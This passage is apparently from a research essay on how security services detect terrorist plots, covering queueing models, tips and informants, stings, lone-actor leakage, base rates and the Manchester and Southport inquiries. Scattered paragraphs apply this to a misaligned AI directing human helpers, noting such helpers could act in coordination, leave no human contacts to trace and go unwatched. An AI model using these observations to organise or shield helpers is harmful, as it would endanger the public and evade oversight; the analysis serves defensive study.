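Removing only the false leads from his equations raises the share stopped from 78 to about 95 per cent. This is again a calculation and depends heavily on the assumed one in ten, but it suggests that better leads could help a busy service more than a large increase in staff. Collecting more information without the people to assess it could even do harm. Feinstein and Kaplan modelled an agency that divides its resources between collecting and analysing information, and found that queues form when it collects more than it can analyse.

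Too many real plots would also overwhelm the agents. Kaplan tried the Israeli example with 2,500 new plots a year instead of 85. Nearly all 50 teams were then busy, and the results imply they stopped only about 29 per cent of the plots.

Such an overload is unlikely if plots begin independently, as Kaplan assumes. He argues that most American jihadist plots came from disaffected individuals scheming separately, and that al-Qaeda did not time them from abroad. That seems fair for his sample, but it would be a poor assumption for helpers who all took instructions from one AI system, since the system could set many of them to work at once. Coordination also puts plotters at greater risk, because evidence from one arrest may lead to others.

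A service might also be slow to recognise a surge. The main results describe a system that has settled down, which takes about two years in Kaplan's first example. He simulated a sudden rise, unknown to the service, from 100 to 150 new plots a year. A year later, there were about 65 undetected plots on average, but a service using the model would have estimated 56.

The duration data are also old. The sample ends in June 2011, and many of the plots in it involved bombs. Nearly all the jihadists who completed attacks in the EU in 2025 used knives, which probably take much less preparation. If so, nine months is too long for many current plots, and the lower rows of the table may fit them better.

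Undercover work also affects the recorded durations. IIASA recounts that in 2012, FBI agents posing as jihadists led a man named Quazi Nafis along for months and supplied the fake bomb he tried to set off outside the Federal Reserve Bank in New York. The length of a plot like that depends partly on when investigators choose to end it. Kaplan's sample predates the Nafis case but includes other stings.

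### What has later work added?

In Kaplan's 2010 model, a hidden plot has the same chance of reaching an attack each day. His own data on how long plots last fit this pattern badly. They fit much better if a plot has two phases, one to settle on a target and a method and another to arrange and carry out the attack, which makes very short plots rare.

Kaplan later showed, in *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2013), that the model's staffing formulas hold without the constant daily chance, as long as the chance of detecting a plot at any given moment is proportional to the chance of an attack at that moment. This is plausible if the steps that bring an attack closer also give other people more to notice. It is less plausible for a plotter who does everything suspicious early on and then waits.

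Other versions cover how a service should use its agents. Kaplan (2013), in *Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies*, compares ways of dividing a fixed number of agents among several groups of potential attackers: equalising the detection rates, preventing as many attacks as possible, or preventing as many casualties as possible. Kaplan (2015), in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*, weighs the cost of agents against the benefit of preventing attacks to find the level of detection beyond which more agents aren't worth their cost.

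Plotters can respond to what the government does. *Differential Terror Queue Games* (2017), by Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, models terrorists who choose how often to attack and a government that chooses how many agents to employ. This drops the assumption that new plots begin at a fixed rate whatever the government does, but the results still depend on what each side can work out about the other.

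Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal control of a terror queue*, asked how many agents a government should deploy as the threat changes over time. They found that it should deploy many against terrorists who are moderately efficient at mounting attacks, and few against those who are very inefficient or very efficient. Very inefficient terrorists give agents plenty of chances to find them. Against very efficient ones, agents are relatively ineffective, so the government gets little for its money.

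The alternative to hiring more agents is to slow the plotters down. Kaplan cites Israel's checkpoints in the West Bank as a measure that makes attacks take longer to carry out.

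## How are plots found?

In practice, agents usually learn of a plot because somebody tells them about it, whereas in Kaplan's model they search for hidden plots. In two studies of foiled American plots, tips, informants and undercover agents exposed the most plots, and intercepted communications exposed far fewer.

### The first clue

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used press reports, legal records and government publications to collect 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Plotters carried out 18, and the authorities foiled 68 (79 per cent). The study included only plots that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. This excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups. None of those had been foiled, so including them would have cut the foil rate to about 31 per cent.

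For each foiled plot, the researchers recorded who first noticed and reported a clue. Members of the public did so in 20 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. The FBI does both police and intelligence work, so the researchers classified its cases by which kind of work its agents were doing when they found the clue. They did not count existing informants as members of the public.

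*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. The authorities stopped 128 of them, 89 of which were domestic. The plotters called off nine, 15 failed during the attempt, and the cause of failure in the remaining 24 is unclear or disputed. Dahl recorded every factor that helped stop a plot, not only the first clue, so his figures count some plots more than once.

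| How the plot came to light | First clue (68 foiled plots, 1999–2009) | Contributing factor (89 foiled domestic plots, 1987–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, informants and undercover agents | 24 (35%) | 66 (74%) |
| Links to known terrorists or earlier attacks | 17 (25%) | not counted separately |
| Ordinary police work, including chance encounters | 12 (18%) | up to 14 (16%) |
| Other suspicious behaviour | 10 (15%) | not counted separately |
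| Monitoring of phones, email or the internet | 3 (4%) | 11 (12%) |
| The plotter's own threats | 2 (3%) | 5 (6%) |
| Intelligence from abroad | not counted separately | 7 (8%) |
| Interrogation of detainees | not counted separately | 7 (8%) |

In 12 of the 24 plots at the top of the first column, a member of the public reported a specific plot. In the other 12, the plotter tried to recruit someone who was an informant or an undercover agent. People also reported vaguer things, such as suspicious behaviour, which brings the public's total to 20. The public is therefore probably a more common source of first clues than informants. Neither study shows how many of the tips came from relatives.

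Informants matter more after the first clue, which helps to explain why Dahl's figure is twice as high. The Fort Dix investigation, for example, began with a tip. In January 2006 the plotters took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee watched it and called the police the next day. The FBI then hired an informant to befriend the men, and later added a second to check on the first. Agents arrested the group 15 months later, when two of the men tried to buy machine guns in a sting. Under Strom and colleagues' rules, this case counts as a tip from the public. Dahl counts tips and informants together as human intelligence, so his total doesn't show which mattered more.

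Ordinary police work comes next among the sources that both studies counted. Six of the 12 cases in the first column began with crimes that often accompany terrorism, such as robbery or counterfeiting. In the other six, which are 9 per cent of the total, officers came across the plot while dealing with something unrelated, such as a traffic stop or a parole violation. Dahl's nearest category, chance encounters with alert officers, is also 9 per cent of his domestic plots. It includes the case of Ahmed Ressam, who was on his way to carry out a bombing in December 1999 when a customs agent at the Canadian border grew suspicious of him.

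Links to known terrorists produced more first clues than police work did, but investigators can follow such links only after someone has found the first terrorist. A human helper who dealt only with an AI system would have no human contact for investigators to trace. The nearest equivalent to a known suspect would be the AI itself, if investigators could read its messages.

Plots are often found through a combination of foreign partners and intercepted messages. In 2009 British officials intercepted emails from a man in Britain to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. The contact was also exchanging emails with Najibullah Zazi, who was in Colorado preparing to bomb the New York subway. A British tip supplied at least some of the early information on Zazi, and FBI agents were following him when he set off for New York. For the 39 foiled plots that took place or originated overseas, Dahl found that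 foreign intelligence or security operations played a part in 22 and human intelligence in 14. In domestic plots, human intelligence was the more common of the two.

Both studies rely on public sources, so they almost certainly undercount intelligence work. This could easily change the order in Strom and colleagues' figures for who noticed the first clue, since eight unpublished successes would make intelligence agencies the largest source. Dahl's result is less sensitive to this undercount, because it would take another 55 domestic plots attributed to intercepted communications to match the number attributed to human intelligence.

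Dahl thinks agencies stop plots when they have precise information about what particular people are planning, and that most of this information comes from local people. He thinks politicians and the press are mostly wrong when they describe prevention, as they often do, as "connecting the dots", meaning that an analyst links scattered information that agencies already hold. Strom and colleagues' study of 68 foiled plots offers some support for his view. The first clue was enough to justify a full investigation in 31 plots, and officers had to follow it up with searches, surveillance or interviews in another 34. The decisive evidence came from links to other investigations or intelligence files in only three.

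However, Dahl studied only unsuccessful plots, so he cannot show that tips and informants were absent from the successful ones. Strom and colleagues did look at completed attacks, and found that the authorities had held a useful clue in 7 of the 18. In one of these, a father told American officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. The officials opened a file but did not add the son to the main screening database, because they had too little specific information. On Christmas Day 2009 he tried to blow up an airliner over the United States. (The bomb failed to go off properly, but the researchers counted the plot as carried out.)

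### How much is luck?

Among European lone actors, luck played a much larger part in the discovery of right-wing plotters than of religiously inspired ones. *'Leakage' and Interaction with Authorities* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016), a policy paper on the 120 European cases that Ellis and colleagues analysed, reported that 88 per cent of interventions against religiously inspired plotters were intelligence-led, while 40 per cent of right-wing plotters were discovered partly by chance.

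The 40 per cent excludes people whom the authorities identified during or immediately after an incident, and the 88 per cent appears to do the same. About 40 of the 120 perpetrators were right-wing and about 46 were religiously inspired, so each percentage must be based on fewer people than that. If half the right-wing perpetrators were identified only when they attacked, for instance, the 40 per cent would represent eight people.

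The percentages also measure different things, since the 88 per cent counts discoveries made through intelligence work and the 40 per cent counts right-wing discoveries that involved luck. If 40 per cent of right-wing discoveries involved luck, at most 60 per cent were purely intelligence-led, which is still well below 88 per cent.

Some plots were discovered through unusual luck. One right-wing plotter was airlifted to hospital after injuring himself while testing a device, and a search of his home then turned up more explosives. Police investigating another for indecent images of children found that he was making bombs. A third was discovered after officers arrested him for urinating on a railway platform.

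The researchers attribute this to security services watching far more of the people around religiously inspired extremism than around right-wing extremism, in line with official priorities at the time. This seems right, though right-wing plotters also more often posted their views and plans online, while religiously inspired ones more often confided in friends or relatives. A service that isn't watching a group will find its plotters mainly through accidents and unrelated arrests.

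A high share of lucky discoveries also suggests that other plots go undiscovered, since presumably not every plotter injures himself or gets arrested for something trivial. In a group that few officers are watching, the plotters who avoid such mishaps may carry out an attack. Human helpers of an AI could well start out with few officers watching them, because few security services would have sources among people sympathetic to an AI.

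### From a TikTok tip to an arrest

An alleged plot against the Mall of America in Minnesota, which the FBI says it stopped in October 2026, shows how several of these sources can combine. According to MPR News' *Teen accused in Mall of America attack plot* (2026), an FBI agent testified that the bureau received information in 2024 that Sheikhdoon Mohamud was posting videos supporting ISIS on TikTok. In the reported testimony, the agent does not say who supplied the information.

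That December, the FBI paid an informant to start exchanging messages with Mohamud, who was 16. The informant had worked with the bureau since 2017. Mohamud allegedly first said he wanted to fight in Somalia, then said he couldn't afford the journey and would attack a target in the United States instead.

Schmidt (2026), in *Minnesota teen accused of plotting terror attack at Mall of America*, reports that agents also went to his home in May 2025. His mother said he was still at school. His father declined to speak to them and said he would pass their details to his lawyer. The messages with the informant continued for another 17 months.

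Prosecutors say Mohamud eventually chose 24 October 2026, the day of an arts celebration at the mall, and arranged through the informant to buy a rifle and ammunition. The seller was an undercover FBI employee. On 6 October Mohamud allegedly handed over $600 in a suburban park, and a police team arrested him there.

Prosecutors charged him the next day with buying a gun to use in an act of terrorism in support of ISIS. On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered him to stay in jail while the case proceeds. No court had tried the charge as of that hearing, so the account of the plot remains an allegation.

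Mohamud was arrested about two years after the first clue, and the FBI was in contact with him through its informant for 22 months of that time. Like many of the plots in START's data, his was detected early but disrupted very late. His lawyer argued that the FBI could hardly have thought him so dangerous if it watched him for that long, that he became serious about ISIS only after a paid adult informant entered his life, and that he had no access to weapons except through the FBI. The prosecutor replied that Mohamud had come as close to an attack as he could have. The agent testified that the informant had repeatedly given him the chance to back out.

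### Do stings stop real plots?

The defence says there would have been no plot without the informant, in which case it should not count as foiled. The prosecution says an 18-year-old who wanted to kill people was looking for a gun and happened to find the FBI before he found another seller. Both accounts could be partly true.

Courts have mostly sided with the government. A defendant can argue entrapment, meaning that the state induced him to commit the crime, but the argument fails if prosecutors show that he was already disposed to do so. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, a comparison of deadly attacks with unsuccessful plots, describes the case of Nicholas Teausant, a 20-year-old student suspected of planning to bomb the Los Angeles subway. The FBI arrested him as he tried to leave for Syria. He said he would never have tried to go without an informant's encouragement, but his social media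 posts made it easy to show that he was already inclined to. According to the study, the entrapment defence had never succeeded in a terrorism case as of 2016.

This legal test establishes whether a person was willing, so it doesn't settle the argument about foil rates, which are supposed to show how many attacks the authorities prevented. Plenty of people might accept a weapon and a plan from a stranger but would never have obtained either on their own.

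The alternatives to a sting also have drawbacks. One alternative is to arrest suspects early. In September 2002 the FBI, first alerted by an anonymous letter, arrested six men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The men pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack, and many observers saw the case as overkill. Dahl describes several early cases after September 2001 as weak for this reason, and suggests that letting a plot run until the suspects try to acquire weapons can be useful when circumstances permit.

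Investigators can instead watch a suspect and wait without getting involved, but this is risky. When a man attacked an army recruiting office in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 2009, the FBI was already investigating him, after Yemeni authorities had detained him with a fake passport. Strom and colleagues think the attack was fairly impulsive, which would have made it extremely hard to predict. A service that watches a suspect without controlling his access to weapons may get no warning before he attacks.

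*American Jihadi Terrorism* gives the best available figures on how common such methods are. Informants took part in more than 64 per cent of the unsuccessful jihadist plots in the United States between 1990 and 2014, and federal undercover agents in 42 per cent. Many cases had both. Neither figure measures the share of plots that were stings, because an informant may only report what he hears.

Stings could inflate the foil rate by creating plots that are then counted as foiled, and START's data on jihadist plots allow a rough test of how far. In those data, intervention stopped 90 of 121 plots, or 74 per cent, before any of the planned violence occurred. If undercover agents took part in 42 per cent of those 90, and none of the plots they joined would otherwise have existed, removing those plots leaves 52 foiled out of 83, or 63 per cent. Removing 64 per cent of the 90 instead, to represent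 every plot with an informant, leaves 32 out of 63, or 51 per cent.

The second calculation is close to the critics' strongest case, and few of them would claim that much. It treats the Fort Dix plot as an FBI invention, although the men had filmed themselves training before any informant met them. It also excludes plotters who approached an informant themselves, as they did in 12 of Strom and colleagues' 68 foiled plots. The true foil rate is probably much nearer 74 per cent than 51, but nobody can say how near without knowing what each suspect would have done if left alone.

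In principle, investigators could use the same method against an AI's human helpers by posing as a misaligned AI seeking help. That could identify willing people before a real misaligned AI reached them. It would also raise the same objection, perhaps more strongly, since most of those people might never have received a real offer.

### What separates failed plots from completed ones?

*American Jihadi Terrorism* compares the two directly, using 271 violent incidents. Its main comparison leaves out the 2002 Washington sniper shootings because one pair of attackers accounted for so many of the killings that they distorted the averages.

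The deadly attacks and the unsuccessful plots differed most in weapons. Plotters intended to use bombs in 67 per cent of the unsuccessful plots, but bombs were used in only 8 per cent of the deadly attacks, most of which involved guns. More than 62 per cent of the deadly attacks targeted ordinary citizens, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the unsuccessful plots. Someone in the group had travelled abroad to train or fight in 38 per cent of the deadly attacks and 23 per cent of the unsuccessful plots, but there were so few deadly attacks that this gap could be due to chance.

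An ambitious weapon is the clearest predictor that a plot will fail, which agrees with Jensen and colleagues' finding on hard-to-obtain weapons. Stings may explain part of this pattern, since undercover agents have often supplied a fake bomb, and a plot with a fake bomb always counts as a failure.

Unsuccessful plotters were also more likely than killers to have been arrested before (38 per cent against 20) and to be American citizens (52 per cent against 28). The researchers doubt that the two groups are the same kind of terrorist. Those who failed may have lacked skill or resources, or the FBI may have begun to pursue less dangerous people after 2001, when it gained wider powers to investigate before violence was imminent. Either way, a foil rate calculated across all plotters overstates the chance of stopping the most capable ones.

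Events during planning seem to affect a plot's outcome more than the defences at the target do. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* summarises a 2007 Homeland Security Institute study of eight plots against aircraft and passenger trains. The factors that most influenced the outcome came before the attack began, and included the plotters' own poor security. Checks at airports and stations were critical, but they worked best when something had also exposed the plot earlier. With only eight cases, this is suggestive at most, though it fits the evidence on first clues.

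Jihadist plots dominate these comparisons, and most of the informants were used against them. *What Went Wrong* (2025), in the journal Crime & Delinquency, makes the comparison for far-right plots in the United States, on the premise that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed. Strom and colleagues covered every ideology, including 20 white supremacist plots and 12 by militias or other anti-government groups. They found plotters from some of the rarer causes, such as opposition to abortion, were disproportionately likely to carry out their attacks. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern resembles the European one, in which the authorities were least successful against the people they watched least.

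Strom and colleagues also found that lone actors carried out 10 of their 35 plots (29 per cent), while groups of all sizes carried out 8 of 51 (16 per cent). Chance could have produced a difference of this size, but START's American data and the Norwegian study of European jihadists show a difference in the same direction. Small groups completed the smallest share of their plots, about one in nine.

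## Why are lone actors missed when most of them show warning signs?

Most of the lone actors in the largest studies told somebody about their beliefs, and many told somebody what they were going to do. The usual explanation for why lone actors are hard to catch is still that they leave little to find. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, summarises the literature this way and refers to their "limited footprint". But those in the studies were missed mainly because the people who knew kept quiet, or because so many harmless people show the same signs that no service could follow up all of them. In some cases officials also mishandled information they already had.

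### What did other people know?

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 per cent of the cases, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody knew specific details of the preparations.

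The European figures are much lower. Ellis and colleagues recorded leakage in 46 per cent of their 120 cases, even though they counted people who only expressed extreme views. Of those who leaked, 35 per cent revealed only their ideology, 44 per cent gave some sign that they meant to act, and 21 per cent shared details of the attack. So about 30 per cent of the 120 revealed an intention to attack.

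The FBI's behavioural analysts studied 52 attacks between 1972 and 2015 for the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), a summary for American water utilities, 96 per cent of the offenders had produced writing or videos for other people to see, and 83 per cent had previously been hostile or aggressive. But someone else became aware of the research, planning or preparation in only 25 per cent of cases.

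| Study | Sample | Others knew of extreme views | Others knew of the intention | Others knew of plans or preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 attackers and plotters | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Ellis and colleagues | 120 attackers and plotters in Europe | 46% | 30% | 10% |
| FBI | 52 attackers in the United States | not given | not given | 25% |

These gaps are too wide to be chance, and the samples probably explain much of them. Ellis and colleagues worked from news reports and often found no information either way, so they must have missed some leaks. The FBI included only attacks that took place, which leaves out every plotter who told someone their plans and was reported to the police in time.

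A leak can also come early. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* cites a 2018 study by Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, in which 86 per cent of the lone actors had told others about their convictions. Other signs of preparation often appeared only after the leakage had begun. However, nobody has a good measure of how much warning time a leak usually gives. Ellis and colleagues tried to measure it, but the dates were missing or unclear in too many cases.

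### Who heard it, and did they report it?

Plotters tend to tell different things to different people. In the 31 American court cases that the leakage study covers, they mostly expressed general support for ISIS in writing, online, to the public. They more often discussed their intentions and plans in speech, offline, with people they took for fellow supporters. So what strangers can see is mostly vague, and the people who hear the details are among the least likely to call the police, unless one of them is an undercover agent. (Agents are probably over-represented in this sample of convicted people.)

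Who receives the leakage also depends on the perpetrator's ideology. In Europe, friends or family received 45 per cent of the leakage by religiously inspired perpetrators but only 18 per cent of the leakage by right-wing ones, who posted 41 per cent of theirs online. Half of the religiously inspired perpetrators changed their behaviour noticeably before the attack, for instance by growing distant from relatives, compared with only 15 per cent of the right-wing ones. A right-wing plotter's family may therefore notice nothing, while strangers on a forum may read his threats and mistake them for the forum's usual talk.

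Many people who notice warning signs take no action. HSToday's *Top 5 Tips From the FBI* describes a US government study of 150 Sunni extremists whose cases had gone through the courts. At least one bystander noticed warning signs in 75 per cent of the cases, but in more than half of those the bystanders took no action. Somebody therefore both noticed and acted in fewer than 38 per cent of all the cases.

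Police1, a website for American police officers, reports a similar pattern. Bystanders had seen signs of radicalisation or preparation for violence in 18 of 20 attackers in the United States, but did not always come forward. Relatives and close friends were best placed to notice but often reluctant to tell the police. Community leaders and company employees were the most likely to report, as the shop employee in the Fort Dix case did, but they see much less of a person's life.

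The authorities usually knew less than the family. A third of the European perpetrators had a previous criminal sanction, compared with an estimated 20 per cent of British adults who have a conviction. But an old conviction for theft is not evidence of a plot, and Ellis and colleagues usually could not establish what the offences were or when they happened. A more relevant finding, from Strom and colleagues, is that the authorities had held a useful clue in 7 of 18 completed American plots (39 per cent). Gill and colleagues found that family or friends knew of the intention itself in 64 per cent of cases. The samples differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect family and friends to know more than the authorities.

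### How many harmless people show the same signs?

All these studies start with people who attacked or plotted and look backwards. They can show what share of attackers leaked, but not what share of people who talk like this go on to attack, which is what a security service needs to know.

A recent case study has the same limitation. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning signs to the man who committed the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 72 per cent of the items present. That figure would mean much less if thousands of angry, isolated men who never hurt anyone scored as high, and a study of one attacker can't show whether they do.

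Researchers have made a few proper comparisons. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 members of the public. The terrorists were significantly more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder, and to be unemployed. The members of the public were more likely to have children or to have been to university. These differences concern people's backgrounds, and a great many harmless people have also been unemployed or in trouble with the police.

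The most relevant comparison for leakage comes from Meloy and colleagues (2014), whose work is described in the leakage study. They compared school shooters with other students whose behaviour had caused concern. Five of eight warning behaviours were significantly more common among the shooters, including fixation on a person or cause and identification with earlier attackers. Leakage was not one of the five, probably because many of the other students had come to notice through something they said. If so, leakage is a good reason to start reviewing someone, but it does little to show which of the people under review are dangerous.

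The FBI reached a similar view of profiling in general. John Wyman, who led the unit behind the study of 52 attacks, said there is "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether a person is a threat (UPI, 2019).

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate test gives mostly false positives when the thing it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 100 of whom are planning attacks. A screen that catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about 50,000 other people.

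The screen flags 90 plotters. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 49,999,900 adults, which is about 50,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

90 ÷ (90 + 50,000) ≈ 1 in 557

The screen narrows the search a great deal, since the chance that a random adult is a plotter is 1 in 500,000. But a service would still have to investigate more than 550 people for each plotter it found, and it would miss ten plotters. Catching those ten as well would raise the chance that a flagged person is a plotter only to 1 in 501, while halving the false positives would raise it to 1 in 279.

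Real risk factors are far worse at picking out plotters than this imaginary screen. For example, if the European figure of 33 per cent for lone actors with criminal records and the British figure of 20 per cent for adults both apply, a search of everyone with a record would cover 33 of the 100 plotters and ten million other people, or about one plotter for every 300,000 people.

A tip from someone close to a suspect can improve the odds a great deal, because a relative or friend has information that the screen lacks. They may know whether he always talks like that, or whether he has started buying weapons. Suppose people close to the plotters report 30 per cent of them, which is roughly what Gill and colleagues' 64 per cent implies if slightly fewer than half of those who know come forward. The odds then depend on how often people report somebody harmless whom the screen has also flagged.

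| Evidence | Plotters | Other people | Chance that the person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 90 | 50,000 | 1 in 557 |
| Screen and a tip, if people report 1 in 100 of the harmless | 27 | 500 | 1 in 20 |
| Screen and a tip, if people report 1 in 1,000 of the harmless | 27 | 50 | 1 in 3 |

A service could investigate everybody at one in 20, and certainly at one in three. The calculation assumes that the tip and the screen are independent. If the same posts that triggered the screen also worried a cousin, her call adds much less evidence.

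However, 73 of the 100 plotters now fail to meet the standard, most of them because nobody reported them. It makes sense to prioritize people who have been reported, but not to ignore everyone else. Some plotters have nobody who could report them, though if they confided in a chatbot, its records might contain the leak.

### How do services choose whom to watch?

MI5's method is unusually well documented because *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023) describes it publicly. Sir John Saunders, a former High Court judge, chaired the inquiry and heard evidence from serving officers in private.

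MI5 opens a "lead" when it receives information that seems to need investigating and doesn't belong to an existing case. If the lead is serious enough, it becomes a priority investigation, graded from P1 (the highest) to P4. In most investigations, officers then sort the subjects of interest into three tiers: the main targets (Tier 1), their key contacts (Tier 2), and people who are probably only marginally involved (Tier 3).

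This is a sensible way to investigate a network, but it ranks people largely by whom they know and what they do for each other. A lone actor who has met one or two extremists tends to appear in someone else's investigation, ranked near the bottom.

Officers close a file when the person no longer meets the threshold for investigation, for instance because he no longer seems to be doing anything that threatens national security. They estimate how likely he is to re-engage and how much harm he could then do, and record the remaining risk as high, medium, low or none. In late 2021 MI5 had about 3,000 subjects of interest under active investigation and more than 40,000 closed ones. Spending one working day on each closed file would take one officer about 180 years. The 50,000 people whom the imaginary screen wrongly flagged would be almost 17 times MI5's active caseload.

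With lists this long, it isn't surprising that attackers were often "known" to the authorities. If five of those 43,000 people attacked somebody in one year, that would be one in 8,600. A service could have every attacker on its list and still have little idea which people on it would attack.

The law also sometimes limits what officers can do. *FBI handling of terror-related tips is flawed, report finds*, a news article on an American inspector general's findings, reports that the FBI had investigated several people who later carried out attacks, but had not arrested them because they had not yet broken the law. One was the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

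### Manchester Arena, 2017

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at the Manchester Arena. He carried out the attack alone but had prepared it with his brother, so the two formed a small cell. Saunders thought it likely that people in Libya also knew something of the plot. Although Abedi was not strictly a lone actor, his case shows how a security service can lose track of someone on the edge of its investigations.

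MI5 first received information about Abedi in December 2010. In March 2014 it made him a Tier 3 subject of interest because he might have been an unidentified man who had acted suspiciously with one of its targets. It closed the file four months later because he had little to do with the people it was investigating. Saunders found that decision reasonable.

More of Abedi's links to extremists came to light in 2015. For part of that year and the next, an MI5 team treated him as if he were a Tier 2 subject in another case, but never formally reopened his file. As a result, nobody had to close it again, which would have required a fresh risk assessment and prompted officers to consider referring him to Prevent, the British programme for steering people away from terrorism. Saunders concluded that they should have referred him in 2015 or 2016, though he doubted that Abedi would have cooperated.

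While investigating Abdalraouf Abdallah for terrorism offences, the police had obtained messages between him and Abedi. They apparently failed to pass these on to MI5 because of human error. Saunders thought the messages probably wouldn't have changed MI5's assessment much.

The most serious mistake came in the last months before the attack, when MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi. Their content is still secret. The officer who assessed the second piece thought it might point to a pressing threat, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day. Colleagues acted promptly once they had the report, but by then MI5 had missed the chance to take an investigative step that Saunders considered justified.

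That step could have led MI5 to treat Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May as extremely serious. Officers might then have followed him to the car where he had stored the explosive. Saunders said there was a realistic possibility of getting intelligence that might have prevented the attack, but he would not say that the attack would probably have been prevented.

A computerised review of closed files had also picked out Abedi by 3 March 2017. Officers were due to meet on 31 May, nine days after the bombing, to discuss the next stage. Saunders did not count this as a missed opportunity, because the review used only information that MI5 had already considered. But it shows the base-rate problem on a small scale, since Abedi was one of many people the review flagged.

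People close to a plotter are a good source of warnings only if they don't share his cause. Abedi's parents, for example, were unlikely to report him because they held extremist views themselves.

### Southport, 2024

The Southport attacker gave far plainer warnings over nearly five years. On 29 July 2024, aged 17, he murdered three girls at a children's dance and yoga class. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, does not name him.

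In October 2019, aged 13, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil. He admitted to the police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times, and the school excluded him. That December he went back with a hockey stick and a knife, intending to kill that pupil, and attacked a different pupil when staff chased him. Over the following years, several organisations and his parents each learned some of the facts.

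| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The Acorns School, which took him in October 2019 | His knife-carrying, searches about school shootings and remarks about violence | Referred him to Prevent three times and asked for a joint assessment of the risk |
| Counter-terrorism police, who handled Prevent referrals | The school's concerns, but not its record of his searches | Closed all three referrals |
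| Lancashire police | The knife-carrying in 2019, and a knife on a bus in March 2022, when he said he had wanted to stab someone | Did not arrest him in 2022 |
| Council social services | The 2019 attack and later violence at home | Repeatedly downgraded or closed the case |
| His parents | In the final week, that he was collecting weapons and still meant to attack someone | Told no agency |

Fulford's main conclusion is that nobody took responsibility for the danger the boy posed to other people. The police thought their job was done once they had made a referral, social services concentrated on risks to the boy himself, and Prevent dealt with terrorism. Each could point to another body that was supposed to be in charge. Several also explained away his violence as a product of his autism, when in his case the autism made him more dangerous.

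The clearest missed chance was the incident on the bus. The two probationary constables who dealt with it knew very little about his past. Fulford found that officers with even a basic grasp of his history would have arrested him and most likely searched his home, where they would have found a terrorist manual on his computer and material for making a poison. He also changed schools that month, and the new school received his records but did not open them until after the murders.

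The parents' silence was arguably the most damaging failure. They feared that the authorities would take their son into care or custody. Fulford concluded that if they had reported what they knew in the last week, their son would not have been free to carry out the attack. Fulford also thought it highly likely that proper risk management from December 2019 onwards would have prevented it.

### Real mistakes or hindsight?

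People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators can easily make this mistake after an attack, because they start with one attacker and look back through a file in which every warning now seems to point to the attack.

Errors are also common enough that an inquiry will often find one. In 2017 the FBI had its field offices check how they had handled terrorism-related tips over the previous three years, and they found problems in 6 per cent of the assessments. If 6 per cent is typical and errors are independent, someone assessed ten times has a 46 per cent chance of at least one flawed assessment (1 − 0.94¹⁰). So an error in an attacker's file doesn't by itself show that the error was the reason he was missed.

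Still, some of the failures at Manchester and Southport were mistakes by the standards of the time. An officer who suspects a pressing threat should report it that day, whether or not an attack follows. The police have good reason to arrest a boy who is carrying a knife and says he wanted to stab someone, even if they can't predict what he will do two years later.

Warnings given before an attack are the best evidence that the signs were visible without hindsight, because the people who gave them did not know the outcome. In December 2019 staff at The Acorns wrote to a police officer that there was "potential for a serious incident" without the right support. Hindsight can also make an organisation's decisions look better than they were. In the Manchester case, MI5 told earlier reviewers that it had taken the two pieces of intelligence to concern ordinary crime or something innocent. When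 Saunders questioned the officers who had handled the intelligence, he learned that they had suspected a possible link to terrorism at the time. He described parts of MI5's official position as "retrospective justification".

Saunders identified several failures that he thought made no difference, which makes his one serious criticism more convincing. Fulford's finding about the parents is also strong, because they knew about the weapons and the intention in the days before the attack. His broader claim about the years from 2019 is harder to be sure of, because agencies would have had to contain a violent teenager, or notice him getting worse, over more than four years.

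Saunders also warned against concluding that services should always assume the worst. If officers treated every ambiguous report as urgent, they would have less time for the reports that matter. A reform that would have caught Abedi is worth having only if the service can apply it to everyone who seemed as much of a threat as he did at the time.

### Young attackers, unclear motives and short notice

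The Southport attacker was missed because of a gap that particularly affects young people with no clear ideological cause. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* explains that Prevent never engaged with him because officials did not consider him susceptible to terrorist ideologies. They had judged the man who committed the Plymouth murders in 2021 the same way. According to The MJ, a magazine for local government, an official review later concluded that they should have taken account of the Southport attacker's obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals, even without an ideology.

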